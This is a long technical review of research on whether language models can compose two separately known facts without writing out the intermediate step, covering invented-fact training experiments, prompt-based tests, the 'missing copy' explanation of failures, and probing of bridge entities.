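GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, can follow longer chains. In a small informal test on 24 newly written prompts, it never did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The prompts included an instruction to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens for any reply.

Four of the prompts are versions of the same question. Belgrade's international airport bears the name of an inventor, and the model has to count the letters in his surname and then give the element with that atomic number. The shortest version uses the name "Belgrade", and the others replace it with longer and longer descriptions of the city.

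| How the question describes the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

A ladder like this works as a partial single-hop check. Astra's perfect score on the first question shows that it can recall the last few facts in the chain, and it can presumably recall where Einstein was born. A missing fact is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in its score from 62% to 20%. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the 95% Wilson intervals for those two scores are about 48–74% and 8–42%.

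However, the percentages don't estimate how often Astra composes facts, because each one measures how reliably the model answers a single question, and the tester picked questions that were instructive. Nobody checked the individual facts separately. As with Gemini, the claim that the model didn't reason in writing depends on what the provider reports, although hidden written reasoning should have improved the model's performance on the longest question.

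Astra's improvement may come from its architecture. It reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once before producing a token. A model that identifies the bridge entity late in the first pass could look up the second fact in the next pass, even if that fact is stored in an early layer. The tester thinks this is a likely explanation but hasn't shown it. If it is right, a low latent score may reflect how many times a model passes through its layers more than how it stores its facts.

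## Supplying the facts through invented data or the prompt

Testers who ask about real facts can't be sure what text a model saw in training. They can filter out suspicious questions, but they may miss some shortcuts and discard some cases of real composition. They can instead give the model facts it can't have seen before, either by training it further on invented facts or by stating facts in the prompt. They then know which facts the model received and that no earlier text linked the head entity to the answer entity. But the model receives these facts in an unusual way, which can itself cause failures.

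### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 chains about fictional couples. Each chain has two facts: the spouse of $e_1$ is $e_2$, and the birth city of $e_2$ is $e_3$. In one chain, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay's birth city is Showing. All the names are single tokens for Llama 3, and many are ordinary English words.

Each chain gives two single-hop questions and one two-hop question. The two-hop question has two model answers, one with the intermediate step written out and one without it. Every question and answer comes in 30 wordings.

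| Chains | Single-hop questions | Two-hop, with a written step | Two-hop, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 | Training | Test | Test |

The training set therefore has

$$450 \times 4 \times 30 + 243 \times 2 \times 30 = 68{,}580$$

question-and-answer pairs. The 450 chains show the model what a two-hop question asks for and give it a reason to learn a general method. A model could also just memorise their combined answers, so the test uses only the other 243. For those, the model has seen both facts, always in separate documents, and never the combined answer.

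Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data. All four learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but they stayed at chance when they had to answer immediately. Chance is about 0.4% if each test chain has its own city.

Accuracy can miss slight progress, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss for the two open models. The loss falls as a model gives the right answer a higher probability. They compared it with the loss after shuffling the answers among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models gave the right city no more probability than a city from another chain.

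A model could pass the single-hop check by memorising the wording of questions, because the check reused questions from the training data. However, the models could also recall the facts while writing out the steps for new two-hop questions, so they had learned more than the wording. The training examples with written steps didn't cause the failure on immediate answers. When Balesni and colleagues removed those examples, or removed all the two-hop examples, Llama 3's immediate answers were still at chance and its written reasoning got worse.

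### Changing where the model stores the facts

A model runs its layers in order, so it can't use the second fact if it stores that fact in an earlier layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues point out that layer order can't be the only obstacle. If models stored facts in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%.

They tested the idea anyway by training layers 0–12 of Llama 3 on only the first facts, then layers 12–24 on only the second facts, then all the layers on two-hop questions, and repeating the cycle once. The loss on immediate answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at single hops and at written reasoning, so the model may have missed some test questions because it didn't know one of the facts.

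In another experiment, they rewarded Llama 3 for representing the bridge entity at the end of the phrase that describes it. At the end of "Russ's spouse", for example, the model's internal state in the tenth of 32 blocks had to represent Hay. In one version, the state had to predict Hay's name as a token. In the other, it had to resemble the model's input vector for that name. Neither version improved the immediate answers.

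This second result is limited because the model learned to represent the bridge entity in the training questions but not in the test questions. We therefore can't tell whether a model that did represent Hay would go on to find Showing. Balesni and colleagues add that their reward covers only the first hop, and that a better reward would also encourage the model to use the bridge entity to look up the second fact.

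### Both facts in one document

Llama 3's immediate answers improved to above chance on the 243 test chains when Balesni and colleagues put the two facts of each chain in the same training document. They always put the first fact first, because models that learn "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A".

They also separated the two facts with other text. A few details about the couple, such as their heights and their love of climbing, made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten brought it back to chance, though the loss stayed somewhat better than chance.

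Balesni and colleagues describe this as successful composition, which seems too generous. They tentatively suggest that a shared document makes $e_1$ directly predictive of $e_3$. A model that has often seen "Showing" a few words after "Russ" can connect the two without using Hay. The SOCRATES corpus search is meant to exclude this kind of shortcut, but here the experimenters created it. The loss with ten other couples doesn't show whether the model is composing facts, since a model that had only learned which names share a document would also do a little better than chance.

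The experiment still supports the decision to filter by searching whole documents for the head and answer entities, at least when the two facts are close together. With the same facts, the same model answered above chance only when the facts shared a document.

### One invented fact and one real one

A half-invented question joins a new fact to one that the model already knows. This still prevents the model from having memorised the combined answer. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, used this design before Balesni and colleagues did, and made two datasets:

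- In one, the new fact is the first hop. The model learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and the test asks what language people speak in John Doe's city.
- In the other, the new fact is the second hop. The model learns "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", and the test asks for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

They ranked all the possible answers by the probability that OLMo 7B gave them and recorded the rank of the right one, counting from 0. A mean rank of 0 means that the right answer always came first. They also repeated the training with some of the model's layers frozen, so that these layers couldn't store anything new.

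| Frozen layers | Mean rank, new fact in first hop | Mean rank, new fact in second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The last row shows that the model's rankings were close to chance before training, since a random order of 20 options would give a mean rank of 9.5. After training, it ranked the right answer first or close to first in both datasets.

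For OLMo to answer two-hop questions, a new first fact has to go into the early layers and a new second fact into the late ones. With either group of layers frozen, it still recalled the new facts perfectly when asked directly, so all of these models would have passed a single-hop check.

The ranks only compare a short list of options, so they don't measure how often the model would give the right answer in its own words. Feng and colleagues also found that the model often generalised only at certain learning rates (the size of each training step). They concentrated on the rates that worked most reliably, so their results show what a model can do under good conditions.

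Balesni and colleagues thought links between people and cities alone were too narrow a basis for a general conclusion, so they made 17 datasets of about 20 facts each, connecting fictional people to real programming languages, countries and other entities. They trained Llama 3 8B on these facts without any two-hop questions. For example, the model learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then had to give the language's creator or release year without writing "Scala" first.

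Across 63 kinds of question, Llama 3 answered over 99% of the first hops, about 65% of the second hops and roughly 20% of the two-hop questions. The 20% counts every question, including those whose second fact the model didn't know. In the earlier notation, where $K$ is the set of questions with both facts known and $C$ is the set of correct two-hop answers, a rough conditional rate is

$$\frac{|K \cap C|}{|K|} \approx \frac{0.20}{0.99 \times 0.65} \approx 0.31.$$

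So the model composed about 30% of the pairs it knew, if every success came from a question whose second hop it knew. This figure is approximate because it comes from dividing averages over many datasets instead of counting individual questions. If a tenth of the right answers were lucky guesses about unknown facts, it would be 28%.

Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts can't produce a score above chance in this experiment, which is nearly right. Nobody had written about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen before, so the model can't have memorised anything about her. It also can't get a lower loss on the correct answers than on shuffled ones by favouring one popular answer for everybody, because shuffling makes no difference to a model that ignores the name.

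But a name can still reveal the bridge entity. One of their examples gives Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model could guess "Finland" from the name and then answer a question about the country without using the new fact. Such guesses can't explain correct answers about her favourite programming language, so they don't undermine the main result. They could inflate the average, though, which testers can easily check by asking the two-hop questions before training as well as after.

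### Models that learn only invented facts

Training small models from scratch on invented symbols gives researchers more control, because the models have no earlier knowledge. Zhang and colleagues taught such a model every individual fact but used only some of the facts in two-hop training examples. They then tested the model on four kinds of new combinations.

| Has the first fact appeared in a two-hop example? | Has the second? | Result on new combinations |
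|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improves later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The model can therefore learn to use a new first fact if the second one has already served as a second hop.

This fits the experiments by Balesni and colleagues quite well. Their 243 test chains belong in the last row, because neither fact appeared in any two-hop example. Their half-invented questions plausibly belong in the second row, since ordinary text sometimes describes Scala without naming it and then says who created it.

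The result from Feng and colleagues fits this pattern less well. Their model had never seen John Doe's new job as mayor in a two-hop example, but it still gave the right name a mean rank of 1.80. A large pretrained model may therefore be more flexible than a small one trained on symbols.

Feng and colleagues also got pretrained models to combine facts when neither link existed in the real world. They assigned a random animal to each city, such as a tiger to Tokyo, and made up two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They first trained models on both kinds of sentence about one group of people, then trained them on only the "dax" sentences about new people and tested them on the "wug" ones. The models generalised much better if the earlier training had shown the "dax" sentences first, or mixed the two kinds, than if it had shown all the "wug" sentences first.

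These chains differ from the fictional couples in two ways. The bridge entity is a real city that the models already know a lot about, and the models have already seen "wug" sentences that depend on the same city. Hay, by contrast, is a new person whom the model knows from only two facts. The familiarity of the bridge entity could therefore explain why Balesni and colleagues find that models can join an invented fact to a real one but not to another invented one.

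An experiment could separate these explanations by adding an invented second fact about a real entity. The model could learn from separate documents that Nadia's favourite language is Scala and that Scala has a made-up mascot. If it could then name the mascot of her favourite language without any two-hop training, the problem with Russ and Hay would lie mainly in the unfamiliar bridge entity. If it couldn't, the problem would lie more in joining two newly taught facts.

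### Facts stated in the prompt

Testers can avoid further training by writing both facts in the prompt. This guarantees the model has the knowledge, provided it can find each fact in the text. Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, without further training, the facts about one target couple and ten others in random order. The model's immediate answers to two-hop questions were above chance, although it had never seen these people before.

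Greenblatt tried a larger version with Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt contained a lookup table for each hop, listing every value the hop could take. The table of physics laureates, for example, starts with 1901 and Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions when it had to rely on memory.

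Opus 4.5 can therefore chain at least three lookups without writing anything down. Greenblatt points out that the task requires no knowledge, since the model only has to match strings between tables. That makes it a good control for questions the model must answer from memory. If Opus 4.5 fails on one of those questions, the number of steps alone doesn't explain the failure.

*Physics of Language Models* reports very different results. The paper tests models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens of text. Each prompt gives three people's birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and then matches each of three new people with one of the first three born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of one of the new people. If Bob was born in the same year as Ann, Ann is the bridge entity and 1987 is the answer.

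The prompt is only seven sentences long, and random guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five percentage points of that. Results were similar for questions about cities, colleges or full birth dates, and for other wordings.

Even the 50% of the best models is weak evidence of composition. If a model composed the facts in a share $p$ of the questions and guessed among the three years in the rest, then

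$$p + \frac{1-p}{3} = 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.25.$$

A model could also reach 50% without composing anything if it always ruled out one wrong year and guessed between the other two. The paper reports each model's result at the best of two or three learning rates, which slightly favours lucky results.

Missing facts can't explain these scores, since every model answered nearly all the single-hop questions when the prompt contained no unrelated text. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the transformers still answered at least 99.5% of them, but some of the other architectures fell as low as 72.5%. Those architectures may therefore fail some two-hop questions in longer prompts because they don't find the facts.

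The contrast with Opus 4.5 probably comes from several differences. Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 further after pretraining, and Greenblatt's best results came from repeating the question and the tables. The models in *Physics of Language Models* are base models, with no such further training, and their prompts state everything once. Size alone doesn't fully explain the contrast, because Llama 3 8B did better than chance on the fictional couples. Meta trained it on far more text and then taught it to follow instructions.

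*Physics of Language Models* recommends putting simple two-hop examples into pretraining text early, because it may be hard to add such a basic skill later. The paper doesn't test this recommendation on its large models. It also acknowledges that larger models trained on more data may do better, and the results with Opus 4.5 suggest that they do.

### When a failure comes from the experiment

When a model fails to compose invented facts, the experiment itself may have caused the failure. Further training may store facts differently from pretraining, where a fact appears in many contexts and among a huge variety of other text. Balesni and colleagues give two replies to this objection.

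Their first reply is that 30 wordings of each fact should teach the fact itself and not just a sentence. The models' success with written reasoning supports this. Their second reply is that models have the same weakness with reversed facts (they learn "A is B" but not "B is A") whether they learned the facts in pretraining or in later training, which suggests that they store facts from both stages in a similar way.

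Neither reply fully answers the objection. Written reasoning shows that a model can produce a fact in a new context, but the model might still be unable to use that fact without writing it out. And two kinds of storage can share one weakness but differ in other respects.

Shi compared the two kinds of fact more directly. Three open models answered 51–54% of a set of two-hop questions correctly from what they had learned in pretraining. After ordinary further training changed the first fact in each chain, they answered about 30% correctly, even though they recalled nearly all the new facts when asked directly. The comparison isn't perfect, because each new fact contradicted an old one, which may have interfered. That problem doesn't arise with fictional people. Still, a tester who measured only the second figure would have underestimated how well these models compose what they know.

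Further training can't be the whole explanation, because models trained only once can fail in the same way. Zhang and Chen trained a standard transformer from scratch, with all the single facts in the same training run as the two-hop examples. It still failed on two-hop questions whose bridge entity appeared in none of those examples. This setup resembles the design with 450 and 243 couples, except that it doesn't separate pretraining from later training.

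Balesni and colleagues also acknowledge that each of their invented bridge entities appears in exactly two single facts and one two-hop fact. Earlier work on small models found that the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts affects whether a model learns to combine single facts or memorises the two-hop answers. A real bridge entity such as John Lennon appears in far more facts of both kinds, although nobody knows whether ordinary training text has a more favourable ratio.

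Failures caused by such features of the set-up are the spurious failures that Balesni and colleagues warn about. Filters for real-world questions are meant to remove spurious successes. Invented facts remove most of these successes at once but make spurious failures more likely.

Testing only with pairs of invented facts can easily mislead. The half-invented questions showed that even Llama 3 8B can combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps. The failure to join two invented facts, which gave the first version of the paper its title, "The Two-Hop Curse", might on its own have suggested that models can combine such facts only in writing.

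A success with invented facts is much stronger evidence than a failure. One clear success above chance, with no shared documents and no revealing names, shows that a model can compose facts silently. A failure could come from the names, the number of facts about each entity, the learning rate or the lack of two-hop examples. Balesni and colleagues report that differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data and paraphrasing didn't explain the gap between their invented and half-invented results, but they don't identify the cause.

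Testers can narrow down why a model fails by giving it the same invented facts in different ways. If the model answers a two-hop question correctly with both facts in the prompt, it understands the question and can take both steps without writing out the intermediate one. If it then fails after being trained on the facts in separate documents, but can still recall each fact, the problem lies in how it stores or retrieves them.

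## Facts a model can state but cannot use in a two-hop answer

When a model can recall two facts separately but can't combine them, testers usually record a composition failure. But the second fact is easier to recall in the single-hop check than in the two-hop question. The prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is" names Lennon, whereas "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires the model to identify him and then find his wife within a single pass through its layers. A model might complete the first prompt with "Yoko Ono" every time and still be unable to retrieve that fact when Lennon is only implied. It is unclear whether such a model should count as knowing whom Lennon married.

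### Two readings of the same failure

The failed-composition reading treats the fact as known:

1. The model answers "Yoko Ono" when asked about Lennon by name, however testers word the question.
2. A model that can do this has the fact.
3. The model also knows that Lennon performed "Imagine".
4. The two-hop question needs these two facts and the ability to join them, and nothing else.
5. The model gets it wrong, so it must have failed to join them.

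The missing-copy reading starts from the way a transformer works:

1. Each layer has its own parameters, so a model can look up a fact only in the layers that store it.
2. If the prompt names Lennon, the name is available from the first layer, and a copy of the marriage fact in any layer will do.
3. If the prompt only implies Lennon, the model identifies him partway through, say at layer 10 of 32.
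4. If layers 1 to 9 hold the only copy of the marriage fact, none of the remaining layers can supply it.
5. The fact is therefore missing where the second hop needs it, and the single-hop check has tested a copy that the two-hop question can't reach.

The two readings differ on whether a right answer to a direct question shows that the model has a fact in general, or only that some layer has it. They lead to different predictions. If later layers need their own copy of a fact, answering two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step should take extra memory, and models should fail on particular facts. If the model can't join facts, it should fail regardless of which facts it has to join.

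### Measuring how many times a model stores a fact

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, examines the prediction about memory. The researchers invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with a name, 17 relations to other people (such as mother or boss) and four properties (such as birth city). They assigned nearly everything at random, so a model can't deduce one fact from another and has to store them all. They then trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters until the models had almost stopped improving.

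For $N$ people, the single facts contain

$$E_1 = N\log_2 N_0 + N\sum_{a}\log_2|V_a|$$

bits of information, where $N_0$ is the number of possible names (about $4\times10^{11}$) and $V_a$ is the set of possible values for attribute $a$. A trained model that is still uncertain about its answers has stored less than this. If it has an average loss of $\ell$ bits per answer and there are $|A|$ attributes, its information content is about $E_1 - N|A|\ell$. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had found in 2024 that well-trained transformers hold up to about two bits of facts per parameter, and the EleutherAI study uses this figure as its yardstick.

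The amount a model needs to store to answer two-hop questions depends on the method it uses. The rough sums below are for 10,000 people and leave out the four properties.

| Method | Bits to store | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used for both hops | 2.6 million | 1.3 million |
| Two copies of each fact, one for each hop | 4.9 million | 2.5 million |
| A separate memory of every two-hop answer | 39 million | 19 million |

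The researchers calculated each model's information content under all three methods and checked which result was closest to two bits per parameter. When the models had to answer immediately, two copies fitted far better than the alternatives. When they could write out the intermediate step, they learned more than two copies would allow and came close to the figure for one copy. A model that has written "Lennon" can process the name in its early layers again, so it needs only one copy of the marriage fact.

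However, the fit is loose. The study's models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter when trained on single-hop questions alone. If that is the real limit in this set-up, counting two copies of each fact, which gives nearly two bits per parameter, overestimates what the models stored, and they may have held closer to 1.6 copies of each fact than two.

The figure of two bits per parameter is also disputed. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could perfectly memorise sets of 45 to 49,920 facts. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They blame short training and limited tuning for earlier findings that capacity grows in proportion to size. Their models also have a separate embedding (the vector that represents a token at the input) for every entity, so the total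 parameter count still grows with the number of entities. The EleutherAI models instead share a fixed vocabulary of about 3,000 tokens. The results may therefore be compatible, but two bits per parameter is clearly not a universal constant.

A second copy might not have to be in the later layers either. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) derives a lower bound on the memory that silent multi-hop recall requires. The bound allows a trade-off between memory in the layers and memory in the embeddings. If an entity's embedding is large enough to encode every answer reachable from that entity, the layers need to store little.

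The EleutherAI study's second test doesn't depend on counting bits. The researchers kept every individual fact in the training data but removed all two-hop questions with certain components, such as a particular person in the first hop or a particular fact in the second. Models that answered immediately never generalised to questions with these components. They did generalise to new questions when each fact had appeared in the same position in other two-hop questions. With written reasoning, models always generalised to questions whose second-hop fact had never been a second hop in training, but results for the other kinds of component were mixed.

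### Facts that have never served as a second hop

This kind of experiment goes back to Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained a transformer on all the single facts in an invented world and on two-hop combinations of most of them. The model had learned its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then it had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations of the facts used in the two-hop examples right. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. It never learned to combine the facts left out of the two-hop examples, even after two million steps.

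Wang and colleagues explain this with a version of the missing-copy reading. The lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers contain a second copy of each fact that has served as a second hop. The model builds these copies because memorising every combined answer would take far more room, but training gives it no reason to put any other fact in the upper layers.

Zhang and colleagues used the same design to separate the two hops. They taught an 8-layer transformer 40,000 facts, of which 38,000 could appear in its 273,600 two-hop examples. Memorising every fact and every example would mean storing 313,600 items, while keeping two copies of the facts would mean storing at most 80,000.

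The four test sets cover each combination of the two kinds of fact. In their names, "I" stands for a fact from the group used in two-hop examples and "O" for a fact from the group left out, and the first letter is for the first hop. If "Lennon performed Imagine" is in the first group and "Lennon married Ono" is in the second, the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" belongs in IO. The table also gives results for a looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice.

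| Test set | First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Used in two-hop examples | Used in two-hop examples | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| OI | Left out | Used in two-hop examples | Improves late in training | 97% |
| IO | Used in two-hop examples | Left out | Near chance | 97% |
| OO | Left out | Left out | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary transformer can join facts, since it gets every II question right. It also knows the facts in the IO set. Its failure therefore depends on the particular fact in the second hop, rather than on a general inability to compose. The looped model's results also fit the missing-copy reading. Its second run uses the same parameters as its first, so a fact it has learned once is available to both hops.

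Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the knowledge isn't missing. They argue that when a model answers a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look anything up. As evidence, they show that a linear formula predicts the model's final state from its state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single-hop questions, but much less accurately for two-hop ones.

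This evidence seems just as consistent with a missing copy, because upper layers that only pass on an answer don't contain the fact. One of the study's remedies trained only the upper layers on the 2,000 left-out facts, supplied as internal states instead of words. Accuracy on IO and OO improved substantially, but this training may well have added the missing copy to those layers. Much of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues is therefore about whether a fact in the lower layers counts as known.

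Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, came up with the four-way split and tested individual facts. They removed certain facts from the second hop of every training example but still used them as first hops. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as second hops, while its answers to other questions got no worse. The more often a fact had served as a second hop in training, the sooner the model could answer new questions with it.

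They also explain why a left-out fact can work as a first hop. A transformer reads from left to right, and in their notation single-hop and two-hop questions both start with the head entity and the first relation. At that point the model is in the same state whether or not a second relation follows, so training on single facts also helps with the first hop. In English this depends on the wording. "Imagine's performer's spouse" starts like the single-hop question, but in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", "spouse" comes before the song. Dataset builders who want to test the first hop could compare the two word orders.

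Shared openings can't be the whole explanation, because the EleutherAI questions have them too ("What was Bob's mother's ...") and the EleutherAI models still failed, even when only the first fact was new to two-hop questions. Those models were small and often close to their memory limit, so they may not have had the capacity to learn a method that works on unfamiliar facts.

### Putting the fact in the right place

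If a missing copy is the problem, showing the model each fact in the second-hop position might solve it. Venuto and Venuto (2026) tried this in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, using a smaller world of 200 entities. They put a meaningless placeholder in front of each fact, so that its relation stood where the second relation stands in a two-hop question, and added no two-hop examples. The model eventually answered all the two-hop questions about left-out facts, compared with almost none under ordinary training.

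In their follow-up tests, however, the model still couldn't use the left-out facts when only those facts appeared in the new format. The facts from the two-hop examples also had to appear in that format. Venuto and Venuto suggest that these shared examples connect the new format to the method of composition that the model has already learned. Seeing a fact in the right position in the text is evidently not enough, and the tests show that the model also needs a compatible way to look it up. These results don't refute the missing-copy reading, because a position in the text is not a layer in the network, and nobody checked which layers had stored the facts.

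### Pretraining exposure and next-token training

The experiments so far use abstract symbols or rigid templates. In June 2026, Karmim and colleagues applied the design to ordinary sentences with their invented biographies, in which each person has a friend and an enemy. Both always come from the person's own group, so the people left out of two-hop statements never serve as bridge entities either. On questions about the left-out people, models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters all got 93–94% of single hops and 1% of two-hop questions right.

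None of the nine additions they tried to the training text raised that 1% above 2%, though eight included two-hop statements about other people. Several additions also damaged the models' knowledge of the left-out people, with single-hop accuracy falling as low as 37%. In those cases, many two-hop errors must come from facts the model can't state. The clearest result comes from the one addition that contained only single facts, where the model answered 97% of single-hop questions correctly but only 1% of two-hop questions.

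Karmim and colleagues call this a failure of pretraining, not a lack of knowledge. Their experiment doesn't show which hop is responsible because, as with the fictional couples in the experiments by Balesni and colleagues, neither fact about a left-out person appears in a two-hop statement. The scores for the other people, up to 76%, are also hard to interpret, because the added text mentions head and answer entities together and the model may have memorised some of the combined answers. Even for these people, it got only about 1% of three-hop questions right, which suggests it hadn't learned a general method.

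Zhang and Chen (November 2026) studied a model that has to predict every word, as language models do, and not only the answer. They built two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The training data contained all the single facts, plus 10,000 two-hop sentences from one world. They tested the model on 2,000 two-hop questions from the other world, whose entities had never served as a bridge in training.

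The standard transformer got at most 1.2% of these right, but it and the other two baseline models also all scored below 32% on new questions from the world with two-hop examples. Because these models hadn't learned to compose familiar facts, their scores are weak evidence about whether a model can compose unfamiliar ones.

Their own looped network, which passes the bridge entity to its second run as if it were a word, is more informative. The best-controlled version averaged 99% on the unfamiliar world at the end of training when it was trained to predict only the answer. When it was trained to predict every word, it peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%.

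A missing copy can't easily explain that fall. Both runs use the same parameters, so they draw on the same set of facts, and at the end of training the model still answered every single-hop question about the unfamiliar world. In 17 of the 18 runs that Zhang and Chen checked, it also still identified the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions. When they supplied the true bridge entity, accuracy rose by no more than 18 points. The model had access to both facts but still failed at the second hop, which makes this one of the clearest known examples of a composition failure.

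In another test, they changed the network to pass on its raw internal state instead of the bridge entity's word embedding. That state still predicted the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions, but accuracy on the unfamiliar world dropped to 3% or less. In the Lennon example, the model had the fact and had identified Lennon, but it couldn't use its internal representation of him to look up his wife.

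These experiments produce at least three kinds of failure that a single-hop check cannot distinguish. The later layers may not contain the fact, they may contain it but require the bridge entity in a different form, or they may have everything required and still produce the wrong answer.

### Reading the bridge entity from inside the model

Testers with access to a model's internal state can at least check whether the model has identified the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues copied the state at the end of the first hop (at the word "Imagine", for example) into a separate prompt that gets the model to name and describe an entity. If the model then wrote "John Lennon", they counted the bridge entity as readable. They did the same for the answer entity at the last word of the question.

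| Model | Bridge readable, right answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | Answer readable, right answers | Answer readable, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 73% | 47% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 71% | 33% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 74% | 40% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 86% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 80% | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 77% | 52% |

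The bridge entity could be decoded in 41% to 78% of cases, and nearly as often for wrong answers as for right ones. All the wrong answers came from models that had passed the check on both hops. Unlike the check, decoding can identify errors in which the model had apparently completed the first hop. Those errors are more likely to come from the second hop.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that the right answer was readable at the end of the prompt in a third to two-thirds of the wrong answers. Taken at face value, this means the model retrieved the marriage fact when the prompt only implied Lennon, but then failed to say "Yoko Ono". That would not fit either reading very well.

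But the method is lenient. It copies the state from every layer into every layer of the second prompt and samples three continuations each time, so a 32-layer model gets about 3,000 chances to name the entity. When a state from a late layer is copied into an early one, the model also runs it through the later layers again, so it may finish a step in the second prompt that it hadn't finished in the original question. A useful control would measure how often the same procedure produces a wrong entity of the same type, such as another singer's wife.

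A model may not use a bridge entity that can be read from inside it. In the small model that Ye and colleagues trained, the bridge entity was readable in 92% of cases while the model was still only memorising and couldn't answer new two-hop questions at all. A model may also have found the bridge entity even when it can't be read. The EleutherAI researchers trained probes to detect the bridge entity and found it hardly more detectable in models that composed facts than in models that had memorised the answers.

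The order in which entities become readable is weak evidence too. Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail because they identify the bridge entity too late. On average, it became readable later for wrong answers in four of their six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. Liu and colleagues used the same technique on longer chains and found that in four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. If the order of decoding matched the order of reasoning, the model would have reached the final answer before identifying the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues found no such reversal in two-hop questions.

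Biran and colleagues corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers by copying a state from a late layer back into an earlier one. This tests the missing-copy explanation more directly, because the state passes through the early layers again. But a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers to try, so some of these corrections could be luck. Counting how often the copies produce some other specified name would show how many corrections are due to luck.

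### Measurements that would separate the readings

The most useful addition to a dataset would be a record of how often each fact appears as a second hop in the training text. Dataset builders already know this for facts they invented. For real facts, if the training data is public, they could search it for passages that describe the bridge entity without naming it and then state the second fact, such as "the wife of the singer of Jealous Guy, Yoko Ono". For the question about "Imagine", they should count only passages that identify the singer by a different song, since a passage about "Imagine" could teach the model the combined answer.

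They would also need to compare facts that the text states directly about equally often. Otherwise, famous facts will have more second-hop uses and higher scores, and popularity could explain both. If success still depends strongly on earlier use as a second hop, many errors that testers now call composition failures are better described as facts that the model can't retrieve for the second hop. A separate record for the first hop would show whether the difference between IO and OI also appears in large models.

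Testers without access to the training text can still learn something by using a grid of questions about each bridge entity. For example, they could take several Lennon songs and, for each song, ask for the performer's spouse, birthplace and year of birth.

| Pattern of errors | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The spouse is wrong through every song, but the birthplace is right | The second hop can't reach the marriage fact |
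| Everything is wrong through one song | The model doesn't identify the performer of that song, or does so too late |
| Errors have no pattern by song or by relation | The model has trouble joining the facts |

Real results will be messier, because the two hops can interact. If the marriage fact is in the middle layers, a model might reach it through "Imagine", whose performer it identifies early, but not through an obscure album track. In that case, any fact the model can reach through the obscure track should also be reachable through "Imagine". Datasets with only one question per pair of facts can't show any of these patterns. Existing datasets probably repeat enough bridge entities to fill part of the grid, though their filters will have left gaps.

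Testers can use invented facts to settle why a model fails to use a fact it can state. They could teach the model three sets of facts until it can state them all when asked directly. The first set would get no further training. The second would get extra direct statements, and the third would appear the same number of times as second hops in questions with other head entities. If only the third set improves on new two-hop questions, the extra practice with those facts as second hops caused the improvement. If the other two sets improve as well, the model has learned something general about joining facts.
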